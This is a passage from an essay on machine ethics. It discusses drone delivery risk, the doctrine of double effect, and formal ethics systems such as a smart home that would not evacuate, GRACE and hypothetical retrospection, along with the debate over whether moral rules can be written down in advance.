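This argument is weaker for convenience deliveries. The residents may never order anything, and those who do benefit only a little. T. M. Scanlon gives the example of a technician trapped in a television transmitter, in severe pain, while millions watch a football match. Scanlon thinks we should stop the broadcast to free him, however many viewers would be disappointed, because their small losses don't add up to outweigh his pain. By the same reasoning, no number of quick toothpaste deliveries could justify one death. Defenders of the deliveries can answer that nobody chooses a victim, and that each resident accepts larger risks every day for trivial reasons, such as crossing a road to buy toothpaste. They are judging the small risk that everyone faced beforehand, while their critics are judging the death that somebody eventually suffers.

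Consent from everyone at risk would settle the matter, but operators could rarely get it, and we don't require it before letting ambulances speed. The 10% disapproval threshold proposed for the Danish blood drone instead gives residents a collective say. A limit on each person's yearly risk would protect residents who are outvoted.

The failing drone raises a different moral issue because the danger already exists. Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson popularised the case of a runaway tram that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think it is permissible to divert an existing threat towards fewer people but wrong to create a new one, for example by pushing a bystander into the tram's path. A drone that steers away from a crowd towards a road with one cyclist is diverting an existing threat. But its operator created that threat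 by launching the drone, and so owes the people below more care than a passer-by who could divert the tram owes the people on the tracks.

The principle of double effect leads to a similar answer. It allows harm as a side effect of a good act but not as its aim or its means. The cyclist's death would be a side effect, because the landing would go better if the road were empty. Both arguments are disputed. Thomson later concluded that a bystander may not turn the tram, because nobody may force a sacrifice on someone else for a good deed if they wouldn't be willing to make it themselves.

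Flights carrying defibrillators or urgent blood would be permissible under most of these theories because their expected benefit is so much larger than the risk to people on the ground, provided that the danger isn't concentrated too heavily on any one street. A busy parcel route is much harder to defend if its yearly risk exceeds what a country accepts from its airports, even when every flight meets the SORA target.

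Better data could change both judgements. Operators could publish every failure and their total flight hours, which would replace the least reliable number in the formula. A trial that randomly assigned defibrillator drones to districts could measure how many more patients survive, but it would need to be large, since even the 2023 study produced only two shocks. Researchers could also ask people who have lived under a route for a year which flights they would accept and how they would share the risk. Their answers might persuade an operator to spread its flights over ten streets, but the cyclist might still have a complaint.

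## Whether the right values can be written down in advance

When a town makes a decision about drones and the people beneath them, somebody has to turn it into instructions that a machine can follow. The six views also differ on a third point, whether people can do this well before they know what situations the machine will face. Some researchers treat it as a difficult engineering problem, in which testing finds the mistakes in early versions. Others think it is impossible in principle, because the right action depends on details that nobody could list beforehand.

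Ranked rules, learned duties and robot constitutions are useful only if the first group is at least roughly right.

### A smart home that would not evacuate

The smart home that refused to evacuate people from a fire had a specification in which almost every line looked reasonable. Dennis and Fisher describe how its designers programmed it to apply the principle of double effect. The house could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. It had four causal rules:

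- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

The designers scored people being safe at +10 and the lights being on at −1, because lights use electricity. They also listed what each action was meant to achieve. An evacuation attempt was meant to get people out, and turning on the lights was meant to result in the lights being on.

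Suppose a fire starts at night. The sensible response is to turn on the lights and evacuate, which has a total score of 10 − 1 = 9. But an action must meet all five of the principle's formal conditions. In the table, *u* is a score, and *x* causes *y* if both happen and *y* would not have happened without *x*.

| Condition | In symbols | Lights and evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action is not bad in itself | *u*(action) ≥ 0 | Met: neither action has a negative score |
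| 2. No intended consequence is bad | *u*(*c*) ≥ 0 for every intended *c* | Not met: the lights are intended and score −1 |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | *u*(*c*) > 0 for at least one intended *c* | Not met: safety is not listed as intended |
| 4. Nothing bad is a means to something good | If *x* causes *y* and *u*(*x*) < 0, then *u*(*y*) < 0 | Not met: the lights (−1) lead to safety (+10) |
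| 5. The total is positive | Σ*u*(*c*) > 0 | Met: the total is 9 |

Dennis and Fisher discuss only the fourth condition. If the lights were off, people could not see to leave, so they would not be safe. The lights are therefore a means to safety, and their score of −1 makes them a bad means to a good end. Raising the score for safety to a million would not change this, because the fourth condition does not depend on the size of the scores.

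The example as printed also fails the second and third conditions. The third would block an evacuation even in daylight, since none of the house's intended consequences has a score above zero. Dennis and Fisher describe the example as simplified, so the original model may have included safety as an intended consequence.

The other three options fail too. At night, turning on the lights alone totals −1. Attempting an evacuation in the dark and doing nothing each total 0, but the fifth condition requires a total above 0. The house therefore has no permissible action, like a drone whose governor has rejected every landing place.

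### Why approval was not enough

Dennis and Fisher use the example of a smart home to argue against a view held by some people who favour explicit rules. On this view, designers can settle whose values a machine follows by asking the people affected to approve the rules, and the approved system is then correct by construction and needs no further checking.

A resident asked to approve the model would probably read it line by line, and each line looks reasonable. Lights use electricity, safety matters far more, and the causal rules are common sense. The fault appears only when someone traces the chain from the lights to safety and applies the fourth condition to it. Dennis and Fisher admit that they missed it because they had not fully grasped what double effect requires, so a resident with no training in logic could hardly be expected to notice it.

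Designers could make people's approval of an automated house more useful by showing them what the house would do as well as its rules. For example, anyone can object to a house that would do nothing during a fire at night.

The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to repair it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then score 0 and the electricity −1. Since using electricity doesn't help anyone see, it would be a side effect of the evacuation, not a means to it. This would meet the second and fourth conditions. To meet the third, the designers would also have to list safety as an intended consequence.

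The repair makes sense for a lamp, but it could also be used to excuse much worse things. Suppose a care robot holds a woman's arms still so that a nurse can give her an injection. A designer could score being held at 0 and her distress at −5, and the distress would count as a side effect. If the designer also scored the injection at +10 and listed it as intended, holding her down would pass all five conditions. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because it is hard to say when a harm is close enough to the means to count as part of it. The designer has to decide this, because the formal conditions don't specify it.

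Another possible repair is to apply the fourth condition only to serious harms. People developed the doctrine of double effect for matters such as killing, and a few minutes of electricity is not a harm of that kind. Someone would still have to decide which harms count as serious.

### One drone and three theories

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) formalises double effect and two other theories and applies all three to the same case. The case is military, but the method is meant for autonomous machines in general. A drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which would save the civilians but destroy the drone and leave the factory exposed. Or it can carry on, destroy the launcher and let the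 missile harm the civilians.

| Theory | Shield the civilians | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Duty-based | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how harms and benefits are compared |

The doctrine of double effect forbids the drone to shield the civilians because its own destruction is the means of saving them. It forbade the smart home's lights for the same reason. A delivery drone that flew into a falling roof tile to protect a child would also violate the doctrine. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake. People surely should, since a drone is replaceable.

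The verdicts also depend on several choices that Bonnemains and colleagues made by hand. The utilitarian version produced no decision until they ranked people above goods. This ranking ignores how large each harm is, so a grazed knee would outweigh the loss of a factory. The duty-based version approved both of the drone's decisions because they had labelled both "good". If they had labelled abandoning the civilians "bad", it would have forbidden the drone to carry on.

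For double effect, they assumed that harming the civilians was proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. The drone may then carry on if each harm needs only one benefit important enough to justify it, because saving the factory is important enough. It may not carry on if every benefit has to be important enough, because saving the drone isn't.

Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge these choices and consider it an advantage that formal methods show where the subjective judgements are. This is a fair point, because a critic can find the line that ranks people above goods and dispute it, though the formalism doesn't determine who is right.

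### People disagree about values

People can also disagree about ordinary household choices. In one scene from *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026), water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. A robot could mop the floor before someone slips or try to comfort her, and neither choice is simply correct.

A manufacturer might let each household choose its own priorities. Han and colleagues tested whether AI models would follow such a choice, using 8,707 computer-generated scenes and ten models that can interpret images. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with these defaults, the models chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. Sometimes they failed to identify which action served the value, and sometimes they had trouble departing from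 their usual choice.

AI models also wrote the reactions that determined which value each action served, so the test is weak evidence of what real residents want. It is stronger evidence that a robot might not follow the priorities a family has written down.

Disagreements are harder to settle household by household when the choice affects someone outside the household. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 16%.

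If Hal takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death scores −10, taking the insulin has an expected score of −5, compared with −8.4 for waiting the full two hours. A utilitarian would therefore take it, but a strict rule against theft forbids this. A care robot that Hal sent next door would need a way to choose between the two theories.

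Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" for doubt about which moral view is right. Kolker and colleagues deal with it by letting the people who must approve a system rank moral theories, with ties allowed. This leaves the choice to people, but Hal and Carla might rank the theories differently.

### Turning "harm" into something a robot can detect

People who agree that a robot should prevent harm still have to tell it what counts as harm. Sharkey asks how a robot could recognise harm, which may be an emotional upset or an injury that appears much later. In their 2018 paper, Dennis and Fisher argue that designers can't easily express wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise, so they use narrower features instead, such as whether anyone is close to danger. A robot can then score well on these features even when a person's wellbeing is poor.

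The governor that monitored people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers used raised voices as a cue that something might be wrong. But a caregiver may raise her voice because the patient is hard of hearing, and a frightened patient may say nothing.

Even a rule about physical objects can be difficult to apply. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* describes a robot that must not knock down a tower of soda cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. The robot can identify the owner of each can by its colour, so it can refuse an order to knock down someone else's tower. But if the operator's tower would fall into another person's, the rule helps only if the robot checks whether the other tower will fall too. The frame problem is the difficulty of working out which of an action's countless effects are relevant. In a care home, those effects include changes in someone's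 mood a week after a remark.

### Conflicts that nobody has ranked

Even clear rules can conflict. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a design that separates moral reasoning from the rest of an AI system. One part uses explicit rules to work out which kinds of action are permitted. The underlying AI model picks the most useful permitted action, and a guard blocks any action that isn't permitted. A human adviser or a committee corrects the rules when the system makes a mistake.

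One example is an imaginary therapy assistant, which the researchers stress is not an endorsement of AI therapists. The assistant starts with two rules: protect private information, and follow a patient's explicit wishes. The second outranks the first. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private and no other rule applies, so the assistant protects the information and does nothing. An adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the danger. The system then adds a third rule, to report foreseeable harm, and ranks it above privacy.

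Another message says the same thing but also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule requires a report, and the rule about wishes forbids one. The adviser ranked the new rule only above the rule that had applied in the first case, so these two rules have no order of priority. The system therefore permits either action and leaves the choice to the AI model.

Jahn and colleagues designed GRACE partly because nobody can inspect the moral reasoning inside an AI model, so it is strange that they let the model decide whether to tell anyone that a person is in danger. They point out that the model can estimate how serious the risk is and whether help would arrive in time. These estimates are useful but don't determine how much the patient's wish should count.

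Designers could look for such gaps before using the system. Three rules make only three pairs to check, although 30 rules would make 435. Software could list the pairs that conflict, but people would have to decide which rule in each pair takes priority. Designers could also run the adviser on invented patients to improve the rules without anyone being harmed first.

### When the outcome is uncertain

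Even a robot with a complete ranking can still be uncertain about what will happen after it acts. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) programmed hypothetical retrospection, a method that Sven Ove Hansson had proposed for people. You imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and ask whether you could still defend it, given what you knew at the time.

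In Hansson's example, you choose between an apple and a coin toss that could win you a holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you have nothing, but you can say that you had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If you take the apple, you have to admit that you gave up that chance, so you should toss the coin.

The program compares the possible outcomes of different actions in pairs. It counts an outcome as indefensible if it breaks a moral principle that the other outcome does not, and if the action that led to it was more likely than the other action to break that principle. The program chooses an action whose possible outcomes are all defensible or, if there is none, the action most likely to have a defensible outcome.

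Suppose the failing drone has a 2% chance of hurting someone if it lands on the roof and a 30% chance if it lands in the park. Landing on the roof is defensible even if someone is hurt, because the park was more dangerous. Landing in the park is defensible only if no one is hurt, which has a 70% chance, so the drone lands on the roof. The ranked policy described earlier could have sent it to the park, because it treated any danger to people as equally bad.

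With a single principle, the method makes the same choice as picking the action least likely to break that principle, but it also provides an explanation that people can follow. The method makes more of a difference when several theories apply at once.

In the paper's main test, a library system can use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to someone with an exam the next day. The recommendation raises the chance of passing from 30% to 54%, with a 5% chance that the other students will find out. If only passing counts, the system recommends the book. If the other students' finding out counts as five times as bad as passing is good, recommending the book has an expected value of 0.29 and staying silent has 0.30, so the system stays silent. At 4.7 times as bad, it would recommend the book.

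The researchers then added a rule against misusing personal data and counted only passing as a benefit. Recommending the book is certain to break the rule, so it is never defensible. Staying silent is defensible if the student passes anyway, so it scores 0.3, compared with 0 for recommending the book. Staying silent would score higher even if the book guaranteed a pass.

Treating two theories as equals is therefore not neutral. By the same scoring, a robot that ranked the rule against theft equally with saving lives would let Hal wait for his delivery, because waiting is defensible in the 16% of outcomes in which he survives, while stealing is never defensible. To avoid this, the people approving the robot would have to rank life above property, which brings back the question of whose ranking to use.

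Kolker and colleagues acknowledge other limits. People had to supply the possible outcomes and most of the probabilities by hand. The program also lets designers mark one kind of good as immeasurably more valuable than another. If they marked holidays as immeasurably more valuable than apples, the program could give up a lifetime supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday.

### Testing, learning and checking again

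Optimists can accept all four difficulties and still think designers can manage them. The smart home's fault was hard to find by reading the model, but a simple test would reveal it. Dennis and Fisher tried to prove that the house would always evacuate people from a fire, by day or by night. They regard this as closer to validation than to verification, because it tests the rules themselves. A nurse or a resident could propose tests like this without knowing about double effect.

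Machines can also learn rules that people can read, as GenEth does and GRACE would. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a machine could learn its users' priorities, store them as explicit rules, and test itself against a standard set of scenarios after each change. The machine would alert someone if the users' preferences seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics. If the therapy assistant's scenarios had included a patient who asks it not to intervene, the test would have exposed the missing ranking as soon as the assistant learned its third rule.

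There is some evidence that experts can agree on rules for a narrow job. Academics reviewed the rehabilitation robot's rules for De Sanctis and colleagues. They generally found the rules correct and asked only for minor wording changes, although one suggested using two complementary rules to better protect patients' autonomy. However, they judged the rules by reading them, which is how the smart home's fault went unnoticed.

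In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) suggests developing a separate ethics for each field of work as a step towards ethical machines. People expect different things from a driverless car and a care robot, and the shorter list of situations in a single field is easier to test.

### Why some people think no list will do

Pessimists reply that a list of rules would never be complete. Sharkey asks how a programmer could make sure that a robot's inaction never led to harm, when the result also depends on what the people around it do. Nallur also doubts that rules chosen in advance can cover every situation.

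Brundage, in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argues that machine ethics cannot guarantee ethical behaviour because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. Even a complete technical solution would not ensure that intelligent machines were good for society. But Brundage accepts that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations. Most optimists could agree with that, and hospitals employ nurses without a guarantee that they will always behave ethically.

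The more radical claim is that morality is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of rules could capture what a morally sensitive person notices. A good carer can tell that one woman's "no" means she is tired and another's means she is frightened, but may not be able to say how. If a designer wrote a rule for each case, a third woman would fit neither rule. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, concludes that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence, but that artificial moral agents may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where this sensitivity matters less.

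That conclusion is more encouraging for drones than for care robots. A town can debate and publish a limit on yearly risk, and a drone can follow it without understanding anyone's tone of voice. Sensitivity does matter when a care robot decides whether to ask a tearful woman again about her tablets. But the robot may not need full competence in such situations if its rule is to stop asking and fetch someone who knows her.

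### What would count as evidence

Researchers often test ethical machines on dilemmas and, as Nallur explains, count a machine as successful if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. Passing such a test is poor evidence that a machine is ethical when people disagree about the answer. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that there is no commonly accepted way to measure how ethical an AI system is, and Dyoub and Lisi call for more systematic evaluations so that people can rate and compare ethical machines.

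Cases with an obvious answer, such as the fire, would make better tests. Nurses and residents who had never seen a robot's rules could write several hundred situations from their own experience and keep those where nearly all of them agreed on the answer. The designers would correct the rules after each round, then test them on new situations from a different home.

If the optimists are right, the robot should make fewer mistakes with each round and do almost as well in the new home. If the pessimists are right, new kinds of mistake should keep appearing at about the same rate, and some corrections should cause mistakes elsewhere, as the smart home's repair could if someone applied it to restraint. The results would apply only to the job tested, so success with medicine reminders would be little evidence about a robot that lives with someone for ten years, and it would not refute the claim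 that morality as a whole cannot be codified. But a care home that still had to rewrite its robot's rules every month after two years would have a good reason to leave more decisions to its staff.
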